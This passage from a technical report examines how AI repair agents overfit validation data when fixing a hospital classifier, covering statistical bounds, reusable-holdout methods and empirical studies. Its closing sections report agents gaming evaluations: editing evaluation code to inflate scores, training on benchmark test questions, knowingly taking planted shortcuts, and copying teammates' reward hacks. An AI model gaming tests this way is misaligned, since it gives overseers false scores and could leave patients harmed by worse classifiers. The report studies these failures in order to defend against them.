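The average excess of 3.3 points says little about how wrong a particular score might be. A guarantee comes from combining two standard results. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one score is far from the truth. For n cases and a classifier chosen without looking at them, the chance that the score is off by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). The *union bound* then adds up the chances for all m candidates, so the probability that any of the m scores is off by more than ε is at most

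2m exp(−2nε²).

Setting this to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2m/δ)/(2n)).

For 20 fixes and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), ε is 8.2 percentage points with 500 patients and 2.6 with 5,000. The bound is much larger than the average excess because it must hold for every fix at once, in both directions, whatever their true accuracies.

Under this formula, adding candidates widens the bound only slightly, because m appears inside a logarithm. With 500 patients, testing 1,000 fixes instead of 20 widens it from 8.2 to 10.3 percentage points. Halving ε, however, takes four times as many patients.

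### When the agent reads the scores

The union bound requires all the fixes to be settled before anyone looks at the selection data. The agent can satisfy this by writing down 20 fixes before testing any of them. If it reads the first score before proposing the second fix, the second fix depends on the same patient data that will be used to test it, which statisticians call *adaptive* reuse of data.

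A contrived strategy shows how badly the union bound can fail. Suppose an agent submits 101 classifiers that predict diabetes by tossing a coin for each patient. On 500 patients, they will score about 50%, some slightly above and some slightly below. The agent then reverses every prediction of those that scored below 50%, and the 101 classifiers now match the recorded diagnoses about 51.8% of the time on average. Next it submits a classifier that takes the majority vote of the 101. The vote combines their small advantages and scores about 64%. On new patients it would still be right half the time, so its score is about 14 points too high. If all 102 classifiers had been fixed in advance, the union bound on the error would have been 9.1 points.

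Lucky gains can accumulate in KC-Agent's slow search as they would if it chose changes by coin toss, because each change builds on the ones before it.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem in machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions, see their scores on a public leaderboard and try again. The paper notes that if a leaderboard publishes every score, its error after k submissions can grow with √k rather than √(log k). Under a standard computational hardness assumption, no efficient procedure can give accurate scores for many more than n² adaptively chosen classifiers.

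The union bound still holds if it counts every fix the agent might have proposed, not only the ones it did. A score on 500 patients can take 501 values, so there are up to 501 possible second fixes and up to 501¹⁹ possible twentieth fixes. With that many candidates the bound is 35 points wide, which is too wide to be useful. The number of possible fixes depends on how much the agent learns from each score, so limiting that information would narrow the bound.

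### Final tests and nested validation

A final test of the winning fix on fresh data is the simplest way to correct its score. With 400 patients and an accuracy near 80%, the new score has a standard error of 2 percentage points and on average equals the fix's true accuracy.

Kaggle competitions do the same thing, scoring submissions on one part of the test set during the contest and ranking entrants on another part when it ends, as Blum and Hardt describe. This makes the final ranking more reliable, but the scores shown during the contest are just as misleading. Likewise, a final test corrects the hospital's estimate of how well its chosen fix works but does not help it choose a better one.

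Setting data aside also leaves less for the search. Schneider and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reserving a separate set for the final choice of settings made the chosen models worse for this reason.

*Nested validation* tests the whole procedure instead of a single fix. With 1,600 recent patients, it would work as follows:

1. Divide the patients into five groups of 320.
2. Set one group aside and run the entire repair loop on the other four, from diagnosis to the choice of a fix.
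3. Score the chosen classifier on the group set aside.
4. Repeat this for each of the other groups and average the five scores.
5. Run the loop once more on all 1,600 patients and install the result.

The average in step 4 estimates how well the loop performs, including any harm from selection overfitting. The five runs may well choose five different fixes, so the average doesn't estimate how well any single fix performs.

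Every choice has to happen inside step 2. Cawley and Talbot compared this procedure with a common shortcut, in which the analyst picks the settings once on all the data and then cross-validates. The shortcut gave a lower error estimate on all 13 benchmarks, even though the analyst was choosing only two settings. The difference was 0.17 points on the diabetes data and 1.19 on the breast cancer data.

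Shortcuts can also favour the wrong method. A second shortcut, used in many published comparisons, takes the median of the settings chosen on the first five splits and applies it to every split. When Cawley and Talbot gave one classifier a very noisy selection score, it did poorly under nested validation, but the median shortcut hid the weakness. This kind of evaluation would make the repair loop that overfits most look better than it is.

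Nesting is expensive for a repair agent because the procedure above takes six full runs. At the prices in Brilliantov and colleagues' experiments, six day-long sessions would cost roughly $200 to $600. The hospital must also erase the agent's memory between runs, because an agent that remembers which fix worked in the first run has already learned from patients who will serve as the test in the second.

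### Paired comparisons and margins

The hospital doesn't need to know each fix's exact accuracy. It needs to know whether the fix is better than the incumbent, which is an easier question because both classifiers can be run on the same patients. Suppose that 500 patients divide like this:

| | Fix right | Fix wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent right** | 385 | 15 |
| **Incumbent wrong** | 30 | 70 |

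The incumbent scores 80% and the fix 83% on the same 500 patients. If the scores came from two different groups of 500, the standard error of the difference would be 2.5 points, and a lead of 3 points would be unremarkable. But the classifiers are both right or both wrong on 455 of the patients, so only the other 45 are evidence about which is better, and the standard error falls to 1.3 points. The fix is right on 30 of those 45. McNemar's test treats each of the 45 as a coin toss, and if the classifiers were equally good, the chance of the fix winning 30 or more would be only 1.8%.

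That is good evidence for a single fix, but not for the best of 20. If 20 useless fixes each had a 1.8% chance of doing this well, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be about 30%. The usual correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of fixes, so each fix has to pass at the 0.25% level instead of 5%. A fix that disagrees with the incumbent on 45 patients would then have to be right on 33 of them, for a lead of 21 patients, or 4.2 points.

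The same rule can include a *margin*, so that the loop installs a fix only if it beats the incumbent by more than a set amount. A margin rejects good fixes as well as lucky ones. Suppose a fix wins, on average, two thirds of its disagreements with the incumbent, which makes it 3 points more accurate. On 500 patients, with 45 disagreements, it has only about a one in five chance of winning the 33 it needs. On 2,000 patients, with 180 disagreements, it would need to win 110 and would do so about 95% of the time. At 200 labels a day, going from 500 patients to 2,000 would take the hospital another seven or eight days.

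The correction assumes that the agent chose all 20 fixes before scoring any of them. If it used the scores of earlier fixes to choose later ones, 4.2 points may not be enough.

### Keeping the incumbent unless a fix beats it

A repair loop needs a rule for the case where none of the fixes helps. The obvious rule is to keep the current model unless a fix scores higher. Rauba and colleagues are inconsistent about whether H-LLM follows it. In their printed algorithm, the loop installs the candidate with the lowest loss without comparing it to the current model. In the text, they write that the loop carries out an action only if it does better than doing nothing, and they describe the experiment on alarms the same way in the appendix. A loop programmed from the printed algorithm would change the classifier after every alarm, even if all the fixes made it worse.

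Adding the incumbent to the list of candidates solves this and takes almost no extra work. H-LLM was more accurate with a more sensitive detector, despite the extra false alarms, and Rauba and colleagues credit this rule for the result.

This result fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the experiment didn't test a version of H-LLM without the rule. A sensitive detector also catches the real shift sooner, which could raise accuracy by itself.

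False alarms did delay H-LLM's recovery in a related experiment. Rauba and colleagues varied the number of cases the detector must process before it can raise an alarm. When they set this number high, the average recovery time jumped. They explain that a false alarm just before the real shift restarted the count, so the detector had to collect a full set of new cases before it could react. Keeping the incumbent can prevent a bad installation, but it does not remove this delay.

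Noise alone can determine which classifier the rule selects. If a false alarm leads the loop to test the same 20 useless fixes, there are 21 classifiers with the same true accuracy, including the incumbent. If their errors are independent, each is equally likely to get the highest score. The loop therefore installs a useless fix 20 times out of 21, and each time the records show an improvement.

The problem is worse if the fixes are slightly harmful. Suppose the incumbent is truly 80% accurate and all 20 fixes are 78% accurate. With 500 patients and independent errors, the best-scoring fix outscores the incumbent about 76% of the time, so about three out of four false alarms would end with a worse classifier in service. With 5,000 patients, this would fall to about 8%. Correlated errors would also make a harmful replacement less likely.

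The comparison favors the fixes because the incumbent is scored once, while the loop scores 20 fixes and reports the highest. On average, this overstates the winner's performance but not the incumbent's. To correct for this, the winner should have to beat the incumbent by a margin that accounts for the number of fixes tested. If the loop tests on the same patients again after later alarms, it has to count the earlier fixes too.

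Another solution is to run a final test on fresh data. The loop picks its best fix on the selection data, then compares only that fix with the incumbent on the final test data. Because the final test makes only one comparison, it needs no correction for the 20 fixes.

### The reusable holdout

The remaining remedies let an agent use the same selection data many times, by restricting what it learns from each reply. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, describes a procedure called Thresholdout. The agent has full access to the training data, while a separate program guards the held-out patients. For each classifier that the agent submits, the program does the following:

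1. It computes the accuracy on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, it replies with the training accuracy.
3. If they differ by more, it replies with the held-out accuracy plus some random noise and subtracts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a fix scores 84% on the training data and 82% on the held-out data, the reply will probably be 84%. The agent could have computed that itself, so it learns only that the two accuracies are close. If a fix scores 95% on the training data and 80% on the held-out data, the reply might be 81%, and the agent learns that it has overfitted. The budget therefore limits how many times the agent can be told that it has overfitted, so an agent that rarely overfits can ask many more questions than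 one that often does.

The noise makes the procedure *differentially private*, which means that replacing one patient in the held-out data barely changes the probability of any set of replies. When this holds, the agent can't use the replies to tailor a fix to particular patients. With a budget of B, noise of size σ and n patients, replacing one patient changes these probabilities by a factor of at most exp(2B/(σn)). For a budget of 10, noise of 2 points and 5,000 patients, the factor is 1.2. For 500 patients it is 7.4, which is hardly any protection. More noise would restore the protection, but with much more than 2 points, the replies would be of little use for comparing fixes.

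### The ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder procedure is based on the observation that a competitor mostly needs to know the best score so far. The program compares each new submission's loss with the best previous loss. If the new loss is lower by more than a margin η, the program announces it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the competitor learns nothing from small fluctuations.

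This restores the counting argument. Losses lie between 0 and 1 and each improvement is at least about η, so there can be only about 1/η improvements, and every other reply repeats the previous score. Blum and Hardt prove that the announced score matches the true loss of the best submission to within an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n cases. The error bound depends on k only through a logarithm, but because of the cube root, halving it takes about eight times as many cases. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can achieve an error smaller than order √(log(k)/n), even if the classifiers are fixed in advance.

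The bound is loose at the dataset sizes a hospital might have. For 50 submissions and 5,000 patients at 95% confidence, it is about 18.5 points even with the best choice of η. It holds even against the cleverest possible opponent. Blum and Hardt's experiments, which used a version of the procedure that sets its own margin, were more encouraging. An attack that badly distorted ordinary leaderboard scores biased its scores only slightly, and on submissions from a real Kaggle contest its ranking was very close to Kaggle's own.

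A competitor with several accounts can extract more information from a leaderboard. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data sufficient for a given error grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Parallel repair agents would create the same problem if each had its own ladder and they shared what they learned. A system with eight agents, such as AIRA2, should therefore send all its fixes through a single ladder.

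Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, go further and reduce each reply to a single bit. Their version works like this:

1. Before using the selection data, fix the maximum number of queries, T, and the maximum number of improvements, K.
2. The agent submits a classifier. A program measures its loss on the selection data and keeps the number secret.
3. If the loss is lower than the best so far, the program stores the classifier as the new best and replies "improved". Otherwise it replies "not improved".
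4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the agent has used up its T queries or reached K improvements, then return the best classifier.

The first submission always counts as an improvement because there is no earlier one to beat, so in a repair loop it makes sense to submit the deployed model first. Every later "improved" result then means that a fix has beaten the deployed model, and if no fix does, the procedure returns the deployed model.

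The proof turns an adaptive search back into a fixed list. Apart from the training data and some random choices that have nothing to do with the selection data, the agent's behaviour depends only on the replies it has received. For every possible sequence of replies, one could therefore work out in advance which classifier it would submit next. The union bound applies to that list, and the list is fairly short. By the j-th improvement, the only thing that the replies have revealed is which queries were improvements. The first query was one of them, so the number of possible histories is at most the number of ways to place the other j − 1 among T − 1 queries:

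Nⱼ = C(T − 1, j − 1).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the score of every best-so-far classifier is then within

εⱼ = √(ln(2Nⱼ/δⱼ)/(2n))

of its true value, where δⱼ is the share of the error probability δ assigned to the j-th improvement. For T = 50, K = 7 and 95% confidence, with δ divided equally, the widths in percentage points are:

| Improvement | Possible histories | Width with 5,000 cases | Width with 500 cases |
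|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 1,176 | 3.6 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 18,424 | 3.9 | 12.4 |
| 5 | 211,876 | 4.2 | 13.4 |
| 6 | 1,906,884 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | 4.7 | 14.9 |

Allowing for fourteen million possible histories only doubles the intervals' width, again because the width depends on the logarithm of the number of histories. If the intervals for the incumbent and a later fix don't overlap, the hospital can be confident that the fix is an improvement, even though the agent chose it adaptively.

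Bertran and colleagues replace Hoeffding's inequality with a tighter one for classifiers whose accuracy is far from 50%. At about 94% accuracy on 5,000 cases, this narrows the last interval from 4.7 points on each side of the score to 2.5 points below and 2.0 above. At 80% accuracy the gain is smaller, and the width would be roughly 3.8 points.

The guarantee holds only if the hospital sets T and K before it sees any results, because choosing them afterwards to make the interval look narrow invalidates the union bound. The replies must also be the agent's only source of information about the selection data. If a coding agent can open the file with the selection patients' diagnoses, limiting the replies to one bit achieves nothing. Finally, the selection patients must come from the population the classifier will serve, which is the hardest condition to meet after a shift.

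The reply "improved" is also weak evidence by itself, since a fix only has to get one more patient right than the previous best. The loop can require a margin here as well. The same bound holds because the counting argument depends only on the number of possible reply sequences.

With the hospital's 400 selection patients, the last width would be 16.6 points, too wide to confirm any ordinary repair. The one-bit reply would still keep the agent from tuning its fixes to small differences in score, and in Bertran and colleagues' tests it lowered the agents' performance little or not at all.

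## How much agents overfit their validation data in practice

The union bound gives the worst case when an agent reuses its selection data. Nearly all the evidence on what usually happens comes from agents that build models for benchmarks, not agents that repair deployed ones. Most benchmarks have thousands of selection cases and draw their training, selection and test data from one population. After a shift, a hospital may have far fewer selection cases, and its data may come from more than one population.

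Some of the evidence still applies to repair. A score can be misleading in a hospital for the same reasons as in a Kaggle competition: the candidate model scored well by chance, the scoring code has a bug, or the agent fitted the model to the cases used for scoring. The measured size of the error is harder to apply to repair, because it depends on the number of cases and several studies report it in percentiles of human competitors. A tiny gain in accuracy can move an entry past many others on a crowded leaderboard, so nobody can convert a loss of five percentile points into a number of misdiagnosed patients.

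### AIRA2 with and without a fixed evaluation

Earlier research agents often stopped improving, or got worse, when they searched for longer. To find out why, Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave AIRA2, Meta's research agent, a strict evaluation protocol and then took it away. The protocol divides each competition's labelled data once, at random, and uses the same division in every run:

- **80% for training.** The agents see these cases and their labels.
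- **10% for the search.** A separate program scores every candidate on these cases. The agents see the score but not the labels.
- **10% for the final choice.** Neither the agents nor the search procedure can use these cases. When the search ends, the candidate that scores best on them wins.

The last 10% is still selection data, because AIRA2 uses it to choose the final candidate. The competition's own test set is the final test data. A drawback of the protocol is that AIRA2 never trains on the reserved 20%, even after the final choice.

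In the version without the protocol, the agents made their own validation splits and reported their own scores. Both versions used Gemini 3.0 Pro and eight GPUs on 30 competitions, with these average percentiles:

| Time | With the protocol | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

The gains reported in the paper's text, 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, are somewhat smaller than the differences between the averages in its results table. Each average has a standard error of about four points, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion that the protocol helped a lot.

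The decline without the protocol is much less certain. Between 24 and 72 hours, the average fell by half a point, far less than its standard error, and the share of runs that won a medal rose from 46.5% to 47.5%. The agents had stopped improving, but these figures don't show that they got worse.

### Noise or memorised data

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that inconsistent evaluation had held earlier agents back more than memorised data had. For example, a diabetes classifier that correctly classifies 60% of patients over 80 and 90% of everyone else would score 88.5% on a validation split where 5% of patients are over 80, but 85.5% on one where 15% are. If all candidates share a split, an easy split helps them all. But if each gets its own, a candidate can gain three points from an easy split, and the search then builds on that candidate and discards better ones.

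Bugs in the scoring code do more damage. In one competition, an agent had to predict which of two chatbot answers a user preferred, or whether the user called it a tie. Its code stored the true outcomes as text but gave the scoring function the numbers 0, 1 and 2 as the possible labels. The function then returned a loss of zero for any predictions. Since no later candidate can improve on a loss of zero, a search that selects models by this score keeps the same mediocre model until time runs out. A repair agent could easily make the same mistake if the hospital records diagnoses as "yes" and "no" and the agent's script uses 1 and 0.

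Picking the candidate with the best search score gave test results that kept rising as the search went on. This is evidence against memorisation, because those results should have fallen if the agents had been overfitting the search data. Choosing on the untouched 10% was only marginally better. With either method, the final choice was about four percentile points or less below the best candidate available.

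This argument is good evidence that AIRA2 did not overfit under the protocol, but weaker evidence about earlier agents. The protocol fixes the split, hides the labels and stops agents from doing their own scoring, all at the same time, and an agent that can't see the labels has little opportunity to memorise them. A run with a fixed split and visible labels would have helped to separate the effects of these changes. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also expect that real overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power.

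### Short prompts and one-bit replies

Bertran and colleagues tested for memorisation by asking how much an agent has to know about the selection data to build a good model. Their experiment used eight datasets, covering census records, synthetic gene-expression data, film reviews, two image-classification tasks, image generation, language modelling and predictions of which chatbot answer people prefer. It went as follows:

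1. An *explorer*, Claude Opus with a coding environment, builds models for up to several hundred rounds. It sees each model's validation score but not the validation cases.
2. Whenever a model sets a new best score, another agent reads the explorer's records and describes the strategy in at most 32 tokens (word fragments).
3. A *reproducer*, a fresh agent, receives only this description, the training data and some basic code. It has no access to the validation data or the explorer's programs.
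4. The experimenters compare the two models' validation scores.

Using 32-token descriptions, the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, for 38 of 41 improvements. This suggests that the explorer's success did not usually depend on peculiarities of the thousands of validation cases, because 32 tokens should be far too few to convey them. The three failures were on the image-classification tasks, where the descriptions left out necessary details. Reproducers that received no description only matched the explorer's first model, so the descriptions helped. One language-modelling strategy could still be reproduced from 16 tokens but not from 8.

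Such short descriptions work because the reproducer already has a lot of knowledge about machine learning. For example, "Fine-tune DistilBERT with a learning rate of 2e-5" is enough to specify a long program. The familiar public datasets probably made reproduction easier, and some of the validation cases may even have been in Claude's original training data. But prior exposure can't explain the gene-expression result, where the reproducers matched all four improvements, because the experimenters generated those data themselves.

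The short description also gives a formal guarantee for the reproducer's model. If the description has at most B tokens from a vocabulary of V, then with probability 1 − δ its validation score on n cases is within

√(((B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ))/(2n))

of its true performance. With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, 5,000 cases and 95% confidence, this comes to 19.6 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, because it treats every possible string of tokens as equally likely, including nonsense. The case against overfitting therefore rests on the experiment rather than the bound.

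The experiment's criterion for a match is also coarse. If the explorer scores 80%, a reproducer can score nearly four points lower and still count as a match, and many useful repairs gain less than that. The explorers' scores on separate holdout data are more direct evidence about overfitting, and they closely followed the validation scores throughout the search on all eight datasets.

In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best, under the one-bit version of the ladder. On all eight datasets, its models scored the same as or slightly higher on holdout data than those of an explorer that saw full scores. Bertran and colleagues suggest that one bit was enough because the agent mostly chose between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to detect from "improved" or "not improved". On the five classification datasets,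 the final validation scores differed from the holdout scores by 0.0 to 1.9 percentage points.

These findings agree with older ones about people. Bertran and colleagues cite Roelofs and colleagues (2019), who found little overfitting in over a hundred Kaggle competitions. They also cite Mania and colleagues (2019), who argued that the models people submit tend to make similar predictions, which makes it less likely that one scores well by luck.

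### When the agent has the validation cases

The same agents overfitted badly in a stress test in which Bertran and colleagues gave them the labelled validation cases and told them their sole objective was to maximise the validation score. For 38 of 102 improvements, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. On every task, the agents trained on the validation data, either by mixing them into the training set or by fine-tuning on them afterwards.

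The experimenters also made overfitting easier by cutting the validation set for one image task from 5,000 cases to 200 and for another from 25,000 to 500, and by adding wrong labels to two datasets. We therefore can't tell how much label access, the instructions and the small samples each contributed to the overfitting. But on three of the eight tasks, they changed only the instructions and label access, and the agents still trained on the validation data.

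Reproducers given a 128-token description fell more than 5% short of the explorer's validation score in all 38 overfitted cases, and in 6 of the other 64. A hospital could check its repair agent the same way, by asking a fresh agent to reproduce each fix from a short description. The fresh agent should get the same improvement from "Convert HbA1c readings above 20 from mmol/mol to per cent", which describes the whole fix. But a short description of forty filters with oddly precise thresholds will leave out most of them. A failed reproduction would justify a closer look at the fix, but it wouldn't prove overfitting, since some good fixes need a lot of detail.

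### A search that overfitted six models

An agent can also overfit severely without being told to raise the score by any means. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) looked for a cheaper way to evaluate agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They asked a coding agent for a method that picks 32 of 107 tasks to run and predicts a model's score on all 107.

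The coding agent had the results of six models. To validate the agent's method, the experimenters fitted it to five of the models, predicted the sixth model's score, and repeated this until they had predicted all six scores. The agent saw the average error and could then revise its method. The experimenters withheld a seventh model's results from the agent throughout.

Over 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell by more than 99%, from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. The error on the seventh model, which was not used to select methods, rose slightly, from 3.90 to 4.00 percentage points.

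The nearly perfect validation score is more informative than the 0.10-point increase, which means little by itself because it comes from only one unseen model. The agent had 642 results (six models on 107 tasks), but it needed a method that works for new models, so it effectively had only six cases. There are about 2 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 tasks from 107, so a great many would match six models' scores by chance. Cross-validation didn't prevent this, because the agent used the cross-validated error to decide what to try next.

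### How much agents lose by choosing wrongly

Toledo and colleagues (2025), whose experiments Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite, found that choosing the final submission by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. Brilliantov and colleagues measured the selection gap for each of their agent designs. They compared the submission with the best validation score, as the agent reported it, with the one that did best on the hidden test data. After 24 hours on 29 tasks, the average percentiles were:

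| Design | Chosen submission | Best submission | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Chain | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Greedy | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Upper confidence bound | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

The best submission from the independent attempts was almost as good as the best from the continuous session. Nearly all of the continuous session's five-point lead therefore came from choosing better among its submissions rather than from building better models. Its selection gap was smaller (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 3.2) than that of the independent attempts (4.3 to 9.6).

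These figures probably overstate the true gaps a little. The "best" submission is the one with the highest score on a finite test set, so some of its lead is due to luck too.

Parallel agents also had trouble choosing their best submission. On 14 tasks, running three continuous sessions side by side raised the percentile of the best submission from 69.3 to 71.8, but that of the chosen one only from 66.5 to 67.8. When the three sessions could also message each other, the gap between the best and chosen submissions grew to 9.7 points. The best submissions from these communicating sessions would have won medals 53.0% of the time, compared with 33.3% for the ones they chose, so their poor results came mostly from choosing the wrong submission.

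Brilliantov and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that scores from different validation splits aren't comparable. An agent usually keeps one split throughout a continuous session, while it designs a new one for each independent attempt. The researchers tried three remedies on independent attempts with a 12-hour budget, where the gap was initially 5.4 points. Stricter instructions about validation reduced the gap to 3.8 points, and a fixed split with hidden labels reduced it to 4.5. Giving every attempt the same simple starting model and validation code reduced it to 2.0.

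The last result fits the hypothesis, but the hidden split fits it less well, since all the attempts shared that split and the gap barely shrank. The confidence intervals are wide, so the hidden split may have helped more than it appears. The shared starting model also lowered the percentile of the best submission from 68.0 to 63.3, perhaps because the attempts became more alike. This narrowed the selection gap without improving the chosen submission, which ended up at 61.2, slightly below the 62.6 without any remedy.

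Selecting a model is even harder when the validation cases differ from the final test cases. *SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) includes a task of this kind, in which an agent has 12 hours to train a language model to work as a coding agent. The agent may validate the model on 73 terminal tasks, which also determine half of its final score. The other half comes from 100 software-repair tasks that the agent never sees. If the model solves about half of the terminal tasks, its validation score has a standard error of nearly six percentage points, and even a perfect validation score wouldn't guarantee success on the software-repair tasks. If the agent used the terminal tasks to choose its model, the half of the final score based on them will tend to overstate the model's ability.

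### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than they first appear to, because they gave the agents very different selection data:

| Experiment | Selection data | Labels visible to the agent | Same scoring for all candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA2 with its protocol | Two sets, each 10% of the labelled data | No | Yes | Kept improving for 72 hours |
| AIRA2 without it | Splits the agents made | Yes | No | Stopped improving by 24 hours |
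| Bertran and colleagues, main experiments | 5,000 to 50,000 cases, or 5 million tokens | No | Yes | Little overfitting |
| Bertran and colleagues, stress test | 200 to 5,000 cases, or 5 million tokens | Yes | Yes | 38 of 102 improvements overfitted |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Six models | Yes | Yes | Near-zero validation error, no gain on a new model |
| Brilliantov and colleagues, independent attempts | A split for each attempt | Yes | No | Gap of 6.8 percentile points |
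| Brilliantov and colleagues, continuous session | Usually one split | Yes | Mostly | Gap of 1.9 percentile points |

Agents that can see their validation labels don't always overfit to them. The agent in the continuous session could see its labels and still chose well, whereas the agents in the stress test trained on theirs. The instructions probably explain part of this difference. Hiding the labels is still sensible because it prevents the worst results, and it doesn't reduce accuracy if the hospital would have kept those patients out of training anyway.

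Consistent scoring matters even when the agent can't see any labels, because two scores can't be compared without it. But it can't make up for a small sample. Aggarwal and colleagues scored all 34 methods the same way on the same six models, and the search still overfitted.

Independent attempts and parallel sessions produce more numerous and varied candidates, so the best one tends to be better. They also create more chances for a candidate to score well by luck, so the agent needs more accurate scores to identify the good one.

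The number of cases probably explains much of the reassuring result in Bertran and colleagues' main experiments. At 80% accuracy, a score on 50,000 cases has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, so even an agent that tried hundreds of models would gain little from luck.

### What a small window implies

The hospital has 400 patients for selecting a fix, less than a tenth the size of the smallest validation set in those main experiments. Suppose it tests 20 fixes, and the correlation between any two fixes' errors is 0.75. The table shows how far the top score exceeds the true accuracy, on average, if all 20 fixes have a true accuracy of 80%. It also shows the chance of picking the best fix if one of them instead has a true accuracy of 82%.

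| Selection cases | Standard error of one score | Average excess of the top score | Chance that the 82% fix scores highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.8 points | 2.6 points | 35% |
| 400 | 2.0 points | 1.9 points | 56% |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 0.5 points | Nearly 100% |
| 50,000 | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | Nearly 100% |

In this example, the hospital misses the best fix nearly half the time with 400 cases, even if the agent never sees a label and the same correct program computes every score. Selection error almost disappears with 5,000 cases. If the agent uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, the excess could be larger.

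However, a fix that raises accuracy by ten points would score highest almost every time, even with 200 patients. A small window is therefore enough to discover that converting the HbA1c values works, but not to fine-tune the classifier afterwards. After finding a large improvement, a repair loop should probably stop until more labels arrive.

Testing 5 fixes instead of 20 also raises the chance of picking the 82% fix, from 56% to 79% with 400 patients. With 20 fixes, the hospital would need about 750 patients to reach 79%. The gain from testing fewer fixes assumes the 82% fix is among the five, so it depends on a good diagnosis.

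With only 2,000 labelled patients, copying AIRA2's proportions would be a mistake, because the search and the final choice would get just 200 each. Since a separate set for the final choice made only a marginal difference for AIRA2, the hospital would probably do better to use all 400 for selection and keep its other 400 for a final test. The rest of the protocol doesn't use up any patients. A separate program can hold the labels and score every fix with the same code. Before the search starts, the hospital can test that code on the incumbent and on a classifier that guesses at random. If the random classifier gets a perfect score, the scoring code has a bug.

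The hospital's 400 selection patients may amount to fewer than 400 independent cases, because they all come from days 7 and 8. Aggarwal and colleagues' 642 results also amounted to fewer than 642 independent cases. Suppose the true difference between two fixes varies from day to day with a standard deviation of two points, because different clinics are open on different days. With only two days of data, this variation causes an error of about 1.4 points in the estimated difference, however many patients come each day. Spreading the same 400 patients over all ten days would reduce the error to about 0.6 points. The hospital could do that with Han and colleagues' random split within each day, but the test would be less realistic.

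## Fixes that pass the test and still cause harm

A larger selection set reduces the role of luck, but a fix can score well on a set of any size and still do harm. The agent may have fitted the fix to the test or altered the test, making the score false. The score may be correct but give little weight to the patients the fix hurts. Or the classifier may improve while the repair damages something else, such as the database that feeds it.

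### False scores

Some false scores are accidental. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe a bug that gave every model a perfect score. In other cases, agents have raised their scores by breaking rules.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) gave agents ten hours on one GPU to train a small language model for a particular benchmark. The agents could search the web and choose their own data, but they were not allowed to train on the benchmark's test data, change the evaluation code or submit a different model. In early runs with simpler prompts, the Codex agent edited the evaluation code to inflate its scores, and Claude downloaded a model that already had the training Claude was supposed to do.

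The researchers then tightened the prompts and used a language model to audit the runs. The audit still raised 23 flags for contaminated training data across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test, repeated them ten times in its training data, and wrote in a code comment that this was meant to overfit. Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems and changed the function names. It also looked up which test questions its model had failed and wrote training examples to match.

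Opus 4.6 had the best average score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-best score and no flags, so capability alone can't explain the flags.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, tested seven agents on tables of numbers, which are closer to the hospital's data. Each task contained a planted shortcut that raised the score on a public test set but not on a hidden one. In one task, many rows came from the same source, such as a person or a device, and the same sources appeared in the training and public test data. The outcome for a row from source e was

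y = β·x + b_e + noise,

where b_e is an offset that the inputs x don't predict. An agent could learn β, which works for any source. It could also look up the source's average outcome in the training data, which captures b_e as well but is useless for a new source. In the hospital, this would correspond to recognising a patient from an earlier visit.

The agents took the shortcut in 82.5% of runs on this task and in 57.1% of runs overall. They took it more often with 100 rows of data (70.7%) than with 100,000 (47.9%), which is a concern for hospitals with small samples. A prompt that warned against such shortcuts lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%, and most of that reduction came from GPT-5.4. Asking the agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it did not help either. Most of their records showed that they had recognised the problem and gone ahead anyway.

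"Cheating" is a harsh word for some of these runs, since half of them included no warning and the stated goal was to raise the public score. A hospital with many returning patients might want its classifier to use earlier diagnoses, but it would be wrong to expect the same accuracy on new patients.

### How cheating spreads between agents

If several agents work on the same repair, they can learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems. Each problem had a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could pass it only by writing code to produce the test's expected answer, which the instructions forbade. When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% broke it after seeing a teammate's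 cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

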